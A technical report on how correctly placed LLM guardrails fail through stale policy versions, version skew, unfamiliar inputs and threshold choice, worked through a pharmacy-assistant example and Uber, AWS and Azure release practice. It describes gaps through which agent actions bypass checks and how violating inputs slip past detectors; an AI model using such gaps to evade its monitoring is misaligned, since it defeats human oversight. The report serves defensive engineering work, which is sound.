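# Why correctly placed LLM guardrails fail: out-of-date policies and classifiers faced with unfamiliar inputs

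## What a runtime guardrail is, and how a well-placed one can still fail

A runtime guardrail is a check that runs while a system built on a large language model (LLM) is in use. It examines an input to the model, an output from it, or an action the model is about to take, then allows, blocks or flags it. Unlike training, this filtering does not change the model itself. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on models in use, similarly defines such a filter as a layer between model and user that blocks or modifies content that violates a documented policy.

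A pharmacy chain might have a customer-service assistant on its website and a written policy on what the assistant may deal with. One rule in the policy forbids advice on doses of prescription medicines but lets the assistant repeat the dose printed on the packet of an over-the-counter medicine. An input check examines each customer's question before the assistant's model processes it. If the question breaks the policy, the customer gets a standard reply that points to a pharmacist. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and an output check examines that answer before the customer sees it.

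OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers of agents (LLM systems that carry out tasks with software tools), contains sample code for much the same arrangement. Its customer-support agent has an input guardrail that runs a second model, whose only instruction is to detect whether the user wants help with maths homework. If it detects this, the guardrail stops the request before the support agent starts.

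### Four kinds of detector

The detector is the part of a guardrail that decides whether content breaks the policy. The simplest detectors use fixed rules. For example, Google Cloud lets developers of conversational agents supply blocklists of words and phrases, which the software matches as whole words, as any mention, or as patterns of characters.

A fine-tuned classifier is a model trained further on labelled examples of permitted and violating text. Llama Guard is a well-known example. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) observes that most guardrails of this kind have a fixed list of harm categories built into their weights, whereas the organisations that deploy them have their own policies, which they revise.

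In principle, an LLM prompted with a policy avoids that rigidity because it receives the written rules along with the content and judges the content against them. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small model built for this task because one platform's policy may forbid what another's permits.

Finally, an activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal states (the numbers the model computes as it processes a text) rather than the text itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that probes need little extra computation because they reuse what the main model has already computed, so no second language model has to process the full text. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) had 12.6 million parameters, under 0.2% of the size of the Llama model they were attached to. Their F1 score, which falls with both missed violations and false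 alarms, was 99% on one benchmark and 83% and 84% on two others, which suggests that a detector's accuracy depends on the data as well as the detector.

### The decision rule, and three ways to fail

All four kinds fit one rule. A detector of version d, working under policy version p, gives the input x a score s, and the guardrail flags x when

s(x; d, p) ≥ T

where T is the threshold. A policy version is one fixed state of the rules, with the date from which it applies. A blocklist is the special case in which the score is always 0 or 1. In a fine-tuned classifier p is part of d, so new rules require new training. With a prompted LLM, someone can replace p by editing a text and leave d as it was.

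Commercial products expose different parts of the rule. Google's Vertex AI, according to *Beyond Training*, offers five threshold settings for each of four categories of harm. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free classification service, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, together with a ready-made verdict. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that customers whose own policies rely on the scores may have to recalibrate. Such an upgrade changes d but leaves T where the customer set it.

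A violating input can get past a guardrail in three ways.

The check may be in the wrong place, so the action is never scored. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and eight designs for placing a control. A gateway in front of the agent can examine tool requests that pass through it, but not a network connection that the agent's code opens directly. By their analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every design short of monitoring in the operating system's kernel, although their test workload exercised only four of the 15. Ordinary guardrails have similar gaps. In OpenAI's framework, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the pharmacy's assistant hands a question to a second agent, which writes to a supplier, neither check covers the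 letter, so a better detector would not help.

The check may apply the wrong rules. Suppose the pharmacy's lawyers decide that from 1 March the assistant may give no dose advice on any medicine. On 2 March a customer asks how many ibuprofen tablets she may take in a day. The question reaches the detector, which still applies February's rules, so it gets a low score and passes. The detector has worked as its builders intended, but its policy is stale, meaning that the software still enforces a version that has been replaced.

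The check may also apply the right rules but score the input wrongly. For example, a customer types "bp meds, missed 2, take 3 now??" and the detector, trained on full sentences, gives it a score of only 0.2.

Logging d, p, T and the score with every verdict helps to tell these cases apart. A missing score points to a placement problem, and an outdated p points to a stale policy. If p is current and the verdict is still wrong, the problem is in the scoring or the threshold. The rest of this report covers stale policies and scoring errors, the two failures that remain when every input reaches the check.

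For some policies, no guard can avoid every error. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string, a guard with no misses and no false alarms exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm returns the correct verdict on every possible output. The theorem doesn't show how often errors occur in practice, which has to be measured.

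### Rates, thresholds and AUROC

The table below lists ten invented questions to the pharmacy's assistant, with scores from an imaginary detector. The detector was built for version 1 of the policy, which applies until the end of February. Version 2, which is stricter, applies from 1 March.

| Question | Score | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I missed a blood-pressure tablet. Do I take two today? | 0.96 | violating | violating |
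| How much of his epilepsy medicine should my son have? | 0.91 | violating | violating |
| Can I halve my antidepressant from this week? | 0.84 | violating | violating |
| My prescription order never arrived. Where is it? | 0.72 | permitted | permitted |
| Which of my heart tablets can I skip? | 0.63 | violating | violating |
| How many ibuprofen tablets may I take in a day? | 0.41 | permitted | violating |
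| Mum is out of warfarin, will half of mine do? | 0.35 | violating | violating |
| Do you stock children's paracetamol? | 0.22 | permitted | permitted |
| Can I return an unopened thermometer? | 0.08 | permitted | permitted |
| When does the Leeds branch close? | 0.03 | permitted | permitted |

Under version 1, five questions are violating and five are permitted. With T at 0.5, the guardrail flags the top five rows, which contain four violating questions and one permitted question, the query about a lost order. The true-positive rate, the share of violating inputs that the detector flags, is therefore 4/5, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of permitted inputs that it flags, is 1/5, or 20%. This pair of rates at the threshold in use is the operating point.

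Changing T changes the operating point. At 0.8 the true-positive rate is 60% and the false-positive rate is 0%, and at 0.35 they are 100% and 40%. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, used two methods to choose T. One maximises Youden's J, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The other maximises recall by setting T just low enough to catch every violating example in the evaluation set, which here means 0.35. In the pharmacy's table, J is 0.6 at all three thresholds, so it gives no reason to prefer one. The pharmacy has to decide how many customers with lost orders it will turn away to catch one question about warfarin.

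The choice of threshold can matter a great deal. Kezins and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts and computed how much of the modelled region a classifier would score above its threshold. For a single classifier based on BERT, an older and fairly small language model, the share was 55% at the threshold chosen by Youden's J and 100% at the full-recall threshold, which they describe as extremely conservative.

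AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random violating input scores above a random permitted one, so it does not depend on the threshold. The table has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs under version 1. Three are ranked wrongly: the lost order scores above both the heart tablets and the warfarin, and the ibuprofen question scores above the warfarin. AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88. It would still be 0.88 if someone set T to 0.97 and the guardrail flagged nothing. A good AUROC means that a good operating point may be available, but the system may not be using it.

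### Three kinds of distribution shift

These figures describe a detector on one set of questions. Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which people built or tested a detector and the data it meets in use. Write x for an input and y for its correct verdict. Their joint distribution factors in two equivalent ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies the kinds of shift by which of these factors change, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) presents the same scheme more briefly.

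| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs | the correct verdict on each input | A branch opens in Lisbon and questions arrive in Portuguese |
| Label shift | the share of violating inputs | what each class of input looks like | Doctors' surgeries close for a week, and questions about prescription doses rise from 2% to 10% of traffic |
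| Concept shift | the correct verdict on some inputs | the inputs | From 1 March the ibuprofen question is violating |

Covariate shift does harm even though every correct verdict stays the same, because the detector only approximates those verdicts. González and colleagues explain that training data can cover some region of the inputs thinly, so the classifier may learn that region poorly, and nobody notices until inputs from it become common. People who try to evade a detector also deliberately change its inputs.

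Label shift is milder. Since each class looks as it did before, the true-positive and false-positive rates hold. The number of flags does not, because the flagged share of traffic equals

TPR × v + FPR × (1 − v)

where v is the share of violating inputs. At the pharmacy's operating point of 80% and 20%, a rise in v from 2% to 10% lifts the flagged share from 21.2% to 26%, with no change in the detector whatever. The share of flags that are correct changes as well. And if someone had calibrated the scores so that 0.7 meant a 70% chance of a violation, the scores lose that meaning.

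The terms in the table have other names, and their definitions can overlap. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, notes that covariate shift is also called "population drift" and label shift "prior probability shift" or "target shift", and that critics find either assumption alone too narrow for common tasks. When a policy determines the verdict on every text, no text belongs to both classes. A rise in violating questions, which is label shift, then changes the mix of inputs without changing any verdict, so it also meets the definition of covariate shift. González and colleagues remove this overlap by reserving "covariate shift" for cases in which the texts within the classes also look different. The Lisbon branch qualifies because both its violating and its permitted questions are in a new language.

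### Why a policy revision is a concept shift

A policy assigns each input x a correct verdict, p₁(x) under version 1 and p₂(x) under version 2. When version 2 takes effect, customers keep asking what they asked the day before, so P(x) is unchanged. But P(y | x) changes for every input where p₁(x) and p₂(x) differ, which is called concept shift. Stale policies and unfamiliar inputs are therefore two forms of the same problem, in which the data used to build the detector no longer match the data it has to judge.

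Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, calls this case "rule-induced concept shift" and includes content moderation among its settings. He isolates the records on which the old and new rules disagree. If a bank lowers its limit for suspicious transactions from 5,000 to 3,000, only the amounts between the two limits get a new label. A detector that reproduced the old rules perfectly would therefore be wrong on exactly the inputs on which the rules disagree, and its error rate would equal their share of the traffic. That share can't be judged from the length of the amendment, because changing a single word can affect a tenth of all questions, while rewriting a chapter on a rare subject can affect almost none.

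*Case as Judge* (2026), which proposes a moderation system that follows policy changes without retraining, distinguishes three kinds of policy revision: adding a new label, changing the boundary of an existing one (as the pharmacy did), and changing the outcome attached to some pattern of content.

The scores of the ten questions have not changed, but under version 2 six are violating and four are permitted. At T = 0.5 the true-positive rate falls from 80% to 67%, because the ibuprofen question is now a miss. The false-positive rate rises from 20% to 25%, because the only false alarm, the lost-order query, is now one of four permitted questions instead of one of five. AUROC falls only from 0.88 to 0.875, because the ibuprofen question happened to score above all but one of the questions that are still permitted. If the lawyers had banned the thermometer question instead, AUROC would have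 dropped to 0.75.

Companies can measure the effect of a policy change on real content. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how experts at the company relabel an existing reference set under the new guidelines and keep the old labels for comparison. Before anyone changes the enforcement systems, Pinterest can see how many items get a different verdict. It then evaluates those systems against the new labels only.

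González and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three for any learned model, because the change happens outside the data and no model can be robust to arbitrary redefinition. Someone has to supply the new definition. When a policy is revised, as Lamaakal stresses, the organisation already has that definition and need not wait for errors to reveal it. The pharmacy knew about the 1 March change in advance because its lawyers chose the date, but it can learn that customers have begun to phrase their questions differently only from its traffic and its mistakes.

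## Out-of-date rules: how policy versions fall out of step

The pharmacy's lawyers chose the date of their revision, but on 2 March the guardrail still applied February's rules. Such delays happen because a system keeps its rules in several copies, and someone has to update each one.

### Stale, out of step or badly written

A policy version is useful only if its text stays fixed. If someone corrects a sentence in version 2 without giving the text a new number, two different policies are called "version 2", and a reader of the logs can't tell which one was used for a given verdict.

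A policy can be stale without version skew, in which parts of one system follow different versions at the same time. If all the pharmacy's servers apply version 1 on 2 March, the policy is stale, but there is no skew. If an engineer loads version 2 on half the servers on 27 February, there is skew, although no server is stale. The updated servers enforce the ban too early and block ibuprofen questions that the pharmacy still wants to answer.

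A current policy can also produce wrong verdicts because its wording is unclear. Version 2 forbids "dose advice on any medicine". If a customer asks how much a "5 ml spoonful" on a packet is, the rule doesn't make clear whether explaining the packet counts as advice. Reloading the servers won't fix the wording. To find out whether the wording or an old version is at fault, the pharmacy can give the question and the newest text to two careful readers. If both reach the verdict the lawyers intended but the guardrail reached a different one, the pharmacy should next check which version the guardrail used. If the readers disagree, someone needs to rewrite the rule.

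*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system in which both problems occur. Uber's guardrail checks customers' messages to its agents, and the agents' replies, against lists of what each agent may and may not handle. Where an allowed list and a blocked list overlap, the classifier receives conflicting evidence, so the maintainers edit the text of the lists to leave one rule for each capability.

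Agents also change as developers add tools and functions. Suppose a company gives an agent a refund tool and nobody revises the agent's lists. The guardrail may then block refund requests even though it runs the newest policy version. That version isn't stale, because nobody has written its replacement yet, so a check that every server runs the latest version would find nothing wrong.

### Where a version is stored

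A single revision has to reach six places.

| Place | What it holds | How it falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | The rules as the organisation approved them | Staff settle a new kind of case by email, and nobody adds it to the document |
| Prompt or rule file | The rules in the form that the detector uses | An engineer translates the document by hand, and starts late or misses a clause |
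| Cached copies on servers | The rules as each server last loaded them | A server misses the update or fails to refresh |
| Threshold | The score at which the guardrail flags an input | Someone chose it under the old rules, and nobody chooses again |
| Training labels | Past verdicts, from which a classifier learned | Relabelling and retraining take far longer than editing a text |
| Test labels | The verdicts that count as correct in an evaluation | The team keeps a familiar test set so that results stay comparable |

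Whether a cached copy can go stale depends on how the server looks it up. Pal and colleagues report that in Uber's system, about 93% of the text in each call to the guardrail model is a fixed preamble of instructions and policy, and the server reuses its earlier computation for that part. A cache of this type normally matches the exact text, so after a revision the old entry no longer matches and the model processes the new preamble from scratch. If a cache instead finds a policy by its name, say "medicines-policy", it keeps returning the old text until the entry expires, because the name stays the same after a revision.

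Thresholds are easy to forget when a policy changes because a number doesn't look like a rule. For the ten pharmacy questions from the previous section, Youden's J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) was 0.6 at each of the thresholds 0.8, 0.5 and 0.35 under version 1. Under version 2, with the same detector and scores, J is 0.50, 0.42 and 0.75, respectively. The threshold of 0.5 that the pharmacy had been using is now the worst of the three.

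Training labels take the most work to update. Uber's engineers tried a fine-tuned classifier, but its performance fell when the boundary between allowed and blocked requests moved, so it needed periodic retraining. They also tried a detector that compares each request with stored examples, but the examples needed constant upkeep for every agent. They settled on a prompted LLM, which is given the current policy lists at each call. The next section covers whether such a model follows an updated policy.

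In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how outdated labels affect a detector's performance. At Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, 20 moderators sorted 50,000 public posts about antagonism between men and women into four levels of risk. A policy revision then changed the labels of 10,000 posts, but not their content. The researchers tested a prompted model that looked up similar posts as examples, and deliberately left the old labels on those examples. Averaged over the four levels, the model's precision (the share of posts it put at a level that belonged there) fell from about 65% to 54%, and its recall (the share of posts at a level that it found) fell by as much. The researchers' own system, which takes a vote among similar posts, received the new labels and lost less than two points on either measure.

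Old labels probably don't account for the whole 11 points. A model that judged the posts from policy information in its prompt, without examples, also lost about four points, so the revised levels may be harder to tell apart. The two systems that used examples also differed in ways other than the age of their labels. Still, the direction of the effect is clear. The labelling procedure may explain why new labels tend to arrive late. The moderators worked in five rounds. In each round, reviewers checked a random 10% of the labels without seeing the earlier verdicts, and the moderators redid the work unless agreement exceeded 95%.

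Out-of-date test labels can stop a team from releasing a detector that follows the current policy. Scored against February's labels, a detector that follows version 1 perfectly gets all ten pharmacy questions right, while one that follows version 2 perfectly gets nine because it flags the ibuprofen question. A team that refuses any release with lower accuracy than the current one would therefore keep the out-of-date detector and reject the correct one. Pinterest avoids this problem by relabelling its reference set before it changes its enforcement systems.

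### What a delay costs

Suppose a new policy applies from the start of Monday and the guardrail receives it at the start of Thursday. The system handles 1,000,000 requests a day, and the old and new versions give different verdicts on 0.2% of them. A detector that is perfect under the old policy is wrong on exactly those requests, for three days:

1,000,000 × 0.002 × 3 = 6,000 wrong decisions

On Thursday, 17 of the system's 20 servers load the new version and 3 keep the old copy. If every server handles an equal share of the traffic, the three add

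1,000,000 × 0.002 × 3/20 = 300 wrong decisions a day

until someone finds them. After 20 days they have done as much damage as the original delay.

They are also hard to find. A customer who asks about ibuprofen on three different days, and reaches a random server each time, has a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of getting at least one answer under the old rules. An employee who checks a complaint by asking the same question once will see the correct refusal 85% of the time, and may conclude that the customer was mistaken. The overall share of flagged requests changes by at most 0.03 percentage points, which ordinary score monitoring is unlikely to detect.

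The 6,000 errors all go in one direction if the revision does. After a stricter policy they are violations that pass, and after a looser one they are needless refusals. The figure is also an upper limit for real detectors. Say a detector judges these disputed requests correctly with probability a, under whichever policy it has. The stale version then makes 6,000 × a errors, and an updated version would have made 6,000 × (1 − a), so the delay costs

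6,000 × (2a − 1)

That is 3,000 errors at a = 0.75 and zero at a = 0.5, because at 0.5 the detector did no better than chance on these requests and a new policy would not have improved it.

All this depends on the 0.2% figure, which an organisation can estimate before the new policy starts. People label a random sample of recent requests under both versions and count the requests whose labels differ. A sample of 10,000 should contain about 20 such requests. That is enough to distinguish a rate of 0.2% from 2%, but not from 0.15%.

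### Rules with a legal start date

Legislation can set the date on which a guardrail policy becomes out of date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate intimate imagery of people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Abreu Advogados, a Portuguese law firm, notes that the article's other prohibitions are already in force. A guardrail policy that follows Article 5 therefore needs a start date for each rule, because a single date for the whole document would be wrong for some of them.

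For a provider whose system has some other purpose, the prohibition applies when such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists "runtime prompt guardrails" and content classification among the possible safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers are also expected to correct misuse that they observe or that others report to them.

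A provider whose guardrail still enforces a weaker November policy on 3 December would have trouble meeting that description, although the preamble doesn't explicitly discuss policy versions. A provider that already blocked all such material in November may have nothing to update.

Some boundaries in the new policy version will be hard for a classifier to apply. The prohibition on intimate imagery covers realistic depictions of identifiable people. It excludes cartoonish images and edits that only change a picture's brightness or background without exposing more of the person. Consent makes an otherwise prohibited image lawful, but a guardrail can't determine consent from a prompt, so the system has to collect evidence of it separately and pass it to the check.

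The prohibition on child sexual abuse material does not apply where a "without right" defence exists under national law. The preamble gives the examples of authorities investigating crimes and legitimate tests of whether a system complies with the prohibition. Because the defence depends on national law, its scope can differ between member states. The correct policy version for a request may therefore depend on the country and on who is asking, as well as on the date.

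Two servers can therefore enforce different policy versions and both be right, if one serves France and the other Poland. An audit that only checks whether all servers hold the same file would raise a false alarm, and it would miss a server that applies the French version to Polish requests. The audit has to compare each decision with the version that should govern that request. Consumer products can avoid most of this complication by forbidding the material everywhere, since few of their customers could claim the defence. For police forces and safety testers, a provider could run a separate system with its own policy.

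### How current products number and spread their versions

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a guardrail service called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* explains that developers edit a working draft and create a version when they are satisfied with it. AWS's reference page for that command, *CreateGuardrailVersion*, describes the version as a snapshot. The application calls a particular version, and its developers can switch it to another.

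Administrators can also impose a guardrail on all model calls from an account or a whole organisation. This feature was in preview when AWS published *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a draft guide for its European cloud. Under that guide, administrators create a numbered version, which nobody can modify, and select it for enforcement. They have to do this separately in every Region, AWS's term for a geographic group of data centres. In *Amazon Bedrock policies*, AWS likewise tells administrators to name a specific version in an organisation-wide policy.

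Naming an exact version in this way is called pinning. It protects an application from unannounced changes, but it also means that version 2 affects no customers until someone changes the reference. A company that operates in five Regions and updates only four has version skew between Regions. It can look for the outdated Region with a command that lists the enforced guardrails, and replies to model calls also include information about the guardrail that AWS enforced. The guide gives no figure for how long a change takes to spread within a Region.

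Guardrails on Bedrock can also overlap. If the organisation, the account and the individual request each specify one, all three apply, and the most restrictive control takes effect. This makes it much easier to tighten a rule than to relax it. If the pharmacy had guardrails at all three levels, it could ban ibuprofen advice by updating just one of them. But if all three banned the advice, the pharmacy would have to update every one to allow it again, because any guardrail with the old rule would keep blocking it.

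In Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, developers edit custom blocklists in place, and the sample calls in Microsoft's guide name a list without a version number. Edits take effect after a delay, "usually not more than five minutes". Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* also gives about five minutes for a new term, and a Microsoft quickstart advises developers who see no match right after an edit to try again a little later.

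A five-minute delay matters little. At 1,000,000 requests a day, about 3,500 arrive in that time, and with 0.2% in dispute, the guardrail gets 7 of them wrong. In the worked example, the three days of human delay caused 6,000 errors.

A bigger drawback of editing in place is that the old list is lost unless the customer keeps a copy. Large revisions also arrive in pieces, since one request can add at most 100 terms. If the pharmacy had to add 1,000 names of medicines, it would send ten requests, and in the meantime the guardrail would enforce a list that matches neither the old version nor the new one. The pharmacy could avoid this by building the complete new list under a dated name and then changing the name in its calls. The limit of 10,000 terms across all lists restricts how many old versions it could keep in the service.

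### When the new version is the faulty one

No company appears to have published an account of tracing an LLM incident to an outdated or faulty version of its guardrail rules. This is only weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because an outdated policy's verdicts look like ordinary verdicts, and a company that doesn't log policy versions can't trace an error to a particular version.

AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that an incorrect or malformed guardrail identifier in an organisation's policy makes every Bedrock call across the target organisation fail. A typing error made while replacing version 1 with version 2 could therefore take all of a company's Bedrock assistants out of service at once, blocking customers' legitimate requests along with any violating content.

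A real example has to come from other software, so it is only an analogy. The security company CrowdStrike sends detection rules to its customers' computers separately from its program code so that it can respond quickly to new threats. On 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty set to Windows machines. In its root cause analysis that August, the company explained that the new rules relied on a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, and its validation software had failed to catch the mismatch. When the program tried to read the missing value, the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many affected machines had to be repaired by hand. The company later committed to releasing such content in stages.

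Guardrail rules are unlikely to crash a customer's computer, but like CrowdStrike's rules they are released as data, which organisations often test less strictly than code. CrowdStrike's customers would have been better off with the old rules on the morning of the faulty update, so speed of delivery alone is a poor measure of a release process.

### Uber's release process, step by step

Pal and colleagues' paper on Uber is the most detailed account so far of how a company releases new versions of an LLM guardrail. Each of Uber's agents has its own policy, with separate lists of allowed user requests, blocked user requests, allowed agent responses and blocked agent responses. All the agents share one classifier, so a new policy doesn't require a new model.

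A revision begins as an editable draft, cloned from the active policy's lists because nobody may edit those directly. An automated tool can group past errors and suggest changes to a draft, but it can't alter labels, approve its own suggestions or change the active policy. When the draft is ready, the system copies its four lists into a fixed snapshot, which later edits to the draft can't affect. The same snapshot goes through all the remaining stages, so the team tests the same text that later reaches customers.

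The team then tests the snapshot on three pools of examples. The "golden" pool contains clear-cut cases that any acceptable version must get right, the adversarial pool contains attacks and difficult borderline cases, and the production pool comes from live traffic. The snapshot has to meet preset standards for security, usefulness, reliability and speed across all three. The team keeps the examples that prompted a change separate from those that test it, and puts near-duplicates in the same group. Otherwise a new rule could pass merely because its author had written it to fit the test examples.

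An experiment on the company's public benchmark shows why accuracy alone would be a poor standard for these tests. The researchers revised their lists twice and scored each version on a third of the data that they hadn't used to write it. From the second version to the third, accuracy rose from 96.1% to 96.7%, and the share of violating messages that got through fell from 5.1% to 2.7%. But the share of permitted messages that the guardrail blocked rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. Each third had roughly 330 permitted messages, so that increase is only about four messages and could be chance, but a rise of the same size across live traffic would affect many customers.

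If the candidate passes, an independent human reviewer must approve it before it goes into production. The system then distributes the snapshot as configuration, without redeploying the software that runs the model. The new version first runs in shadow mode, where it judges a sample of live traffic without affecting users. It then enforces its verdicts in a limited rollout before becoming the active version. If a problem appears at any stage, the team stops and keeps or restores the previous snapshot.

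A limited rollout deliberately creates version skew, which is safe because the team can see it. For every interaction, the system logs the decision, agent, policy version, response time and outcome. In the worked example, one query of such a log would reveal the decisions made by the three forgotten servers, the 15% of Thursday's total that still carried the old version number.

Uber keeps a shared blocklist of common attack patterns that every agent's policy refers to, so an entry added once applies everywhere. This makes updates quick, but it suggests that an agent's guardrail can change after a reviewer has approved its fixed snapshot. Pal and colleagues don't explain how edits to the shared list pass through the stages described above. A log of decisions would need to include the version numbers of both the shared list and the agent's policy.

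They report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% and wrongly allows under 2% "across various agents". These figures look good, but the paper gives no sample size and doesn't say what the 2% is a share of. On the benchmark, the researchers count misses as a share of violating messages. If the production figure is instead a share of all messages, and violations make up less than 2% of traffic, a guardrail that blocked nothing would also wrongly allow under 2%.

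Even on the favourable reading, a team would need at least 149 confirmed violations, with none missed, to show with 95% confidence that a guardrail misses under 2% of violations. The paper's offline results are also worse. On the benchmark, the guardrail with its best lists missed 4.7% of violating messages and blocked 3.6% of permitted ones. In an earlier test on one of Uber's production agents, the model that Uber later deployed let through 15% of a set of general attacks. Live traffic may well be easier than test sets made to be hard, which would explain the difference, but the paper doesn't show that it is.

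### Disagreement, errors and emergencies

Shadow mode counts the requests on which the new version disagrees with the active one. Pal and colleagues warn against reading this count as the new version's error rate. The two versions should disagree after a policy revision. In the worked example, the right number of disagreements is 2,000 a day, and a new version with none would not reflect the revision at all.

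Suppose the candidate disagrees with the active version on 2,600 requests in a day, and the active version still applies the old rules perfectly. Reviewers check a random sample of the 2,600 and find that the candidate is right in 70% of cases. The candidate has therefore made about 1,820 of the 2,000 intended changes and about 780 new mistakes.

The other 180 intended changes are missing from the count because both versions give the same outdated verdict on those requests. A random sample of the requests on which the versions agree would find few of them, since they make up fewer than one in 5,000 of some 997,000 requests. Uber also has a stronger model judge production examples without seeing the guardrail's verdict. Reviewers then settle the cases where the two differ and a sample of those where they agree. This could expose some of the 180 if the stronger model works from the new lists.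 A more direct method is to write test questions from the amendment and add them to the golden pool before the shadow run begins. The pharmacy would need several dozen questions about over-the-counter doses, in all the forms that customers use.

The more serious objection to a process with this many stages is that the old rules stay in force until it is finished. Pal and colleagues don't report how long the stages take or describe a faster route for emergencies. In the worked example, each extra day adds 2,000 wrong decisions.

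Whether to skip a stage depends on what the stage would catch. Suppose one release in ten has a serious fault, and the team takes six hours to notice it and go back. If the fault makes the guardrail misjudge 1% of requests, releasing without a day in shadow mode costs on average

0.1 × 10,000 × 6/24 = 250 wrong decisions

which is far less than the 2,000 that the extra day would cost. If the fault blocks every request, the average cost is 25,000, and the day is well worth waiting for. Total failures, however, are quick to detect. A run through the golden pool and a few minutes of enforcement on a single server would reveal most of them. In an emergency it therefore makes sense to keep those checks and leave the search for subtler errors until after the release. The sums count all errors as equal, which they seldom are. If the urgent rule concerns a medicine that has turned out to be dangerous,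 a missed violation is much worse than a needless refusal, and the case for speed is stronger.

Most revisions aren't urgent, so a long release process leaves a policy out of date only when it starts too late. The EU, for example, published its new prohibitions 131 days before they apply, so a provider can finish its tests and shadow run in November and still be on time.

Rollback needs more planning when the law sets the date on which rules change. On 1 December a provider can safely restore the previous snapshot, but on 3 December that snapshot contains rules that no longer match the law, and restoring it would make the policy out of date again. The provider needs a cruder but lawful version ready for that case, such as one that blocks the whole category of request until the team has repaired the precise rule.

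## Whether a classifier follows the policy it is given

Even if every server has loaded the new policy text and the logs show the right version number for every verdict, the guardrail may not follow the new policy. To follow it, the detector must also read the text, base its verdicts on it, and apply it consistently.

### Detectors with a policy in their weights

Fine-tuned classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard learn their policy from labels and store it in their weights. Each label reflects how somebody applied the rules on the day of labelling. If the pharmacy trained a classifier on 5,000 questions labelled under version 1, the classifier would keep passing questions about ibuprofen tablets after version 2 reached the server.

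A team that trains on someone else's dataset also adopts its policy. Bai, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, combined publicly available safety datasets to train a detector at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The datasets followed different labelling rules, so merging them directly would have trained the model on contradictory labels. To avoid this, the team had language models check or redo the labels under one set of definitions.

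Labels also reflect the habits of whoever applied the policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues reviewed 1,000 posts that the social network Bluesky had labelled as harmful, and judged only 84% of them unsafe under Bluesky's own categories (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026). A classifier trained on Bluesky's labels would learn to flag posts like the other 16% too.

Other detectors receive the policy at run time, as part of each input. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons over a developer's written policy to produce a label with an explanation. SingGuard checks text and images against a list of rules and names the rule that the content breaks. LPG, from Johns Hopkins University, returns the numbers of the violated rules, and AdaGuard,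 from the bank Capital One, gives a separate verdict on each policy in a list.

Llama Guard's prompt includes a list of categories, which a developer can replace. But a model that sees much the same list throughout its training can learn the right verdicts from the content alone, so the training does little to teach it to use the list.

To test AdaGuard on unfamiliar policies, Kazemi Rad and colleagues set aside 20 categories of input before they wrote any training policies. AdaGuard's F1 score on these was 88%. A model listed as "SafeGuard-20b", apparently the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, scored 87%, and Google's general-purpose Gemma 4 scored 89%. Even three detectors with fixed categories scored between 71% and 78%. The researchers had derived their policies from the categories of public safety datasets, and much of what violates one such policy would violate almost any other, so a detector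 can do fairly well on new policies without using them.

### One message under two policies

A better test gives the detector the same content twice, under two policies that require opposite verdicts.

Suppose version 3 of the pharmacy's policy takes effect on 1 June and adds an exemption to the ban on dose advice, allowing the assistant to repeat the dose printed on a box of children's paracetamol. The table shows how three imaginary detectors judge two questions under versions 2 and 3.

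| Question | Correct verdicts | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What dose does the children's paracetamol box give for age six? | block, then allow | block, then block | block, then allow | block, then allow |
| The dose on the box isn't working. Can I give her double? | block, then block | block, then block | block, then allow | block, then block |

Detector A has memorised that questions about doses are violations, so it still blocks the first question after the exemption takes effect. Detector B classifies the first question correctly under both versions, but only because it now allows every question about the medicine named in the exemption. Detector C follows the rule. The second question distinguishes B from C. Without such controls, a test would give a detector a better score for becoming more lenient.

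A's failure would barely lower its score on an ordinary accuracy test. If 5 of 1,000 test questions are about the printed dose and A gets only those wrong, its accuracy under version 3 is 99.5%. But if the pharmacy tests A on those five questions under both versions, and counts a question as correct only when both verdicts are right, A scores zero.

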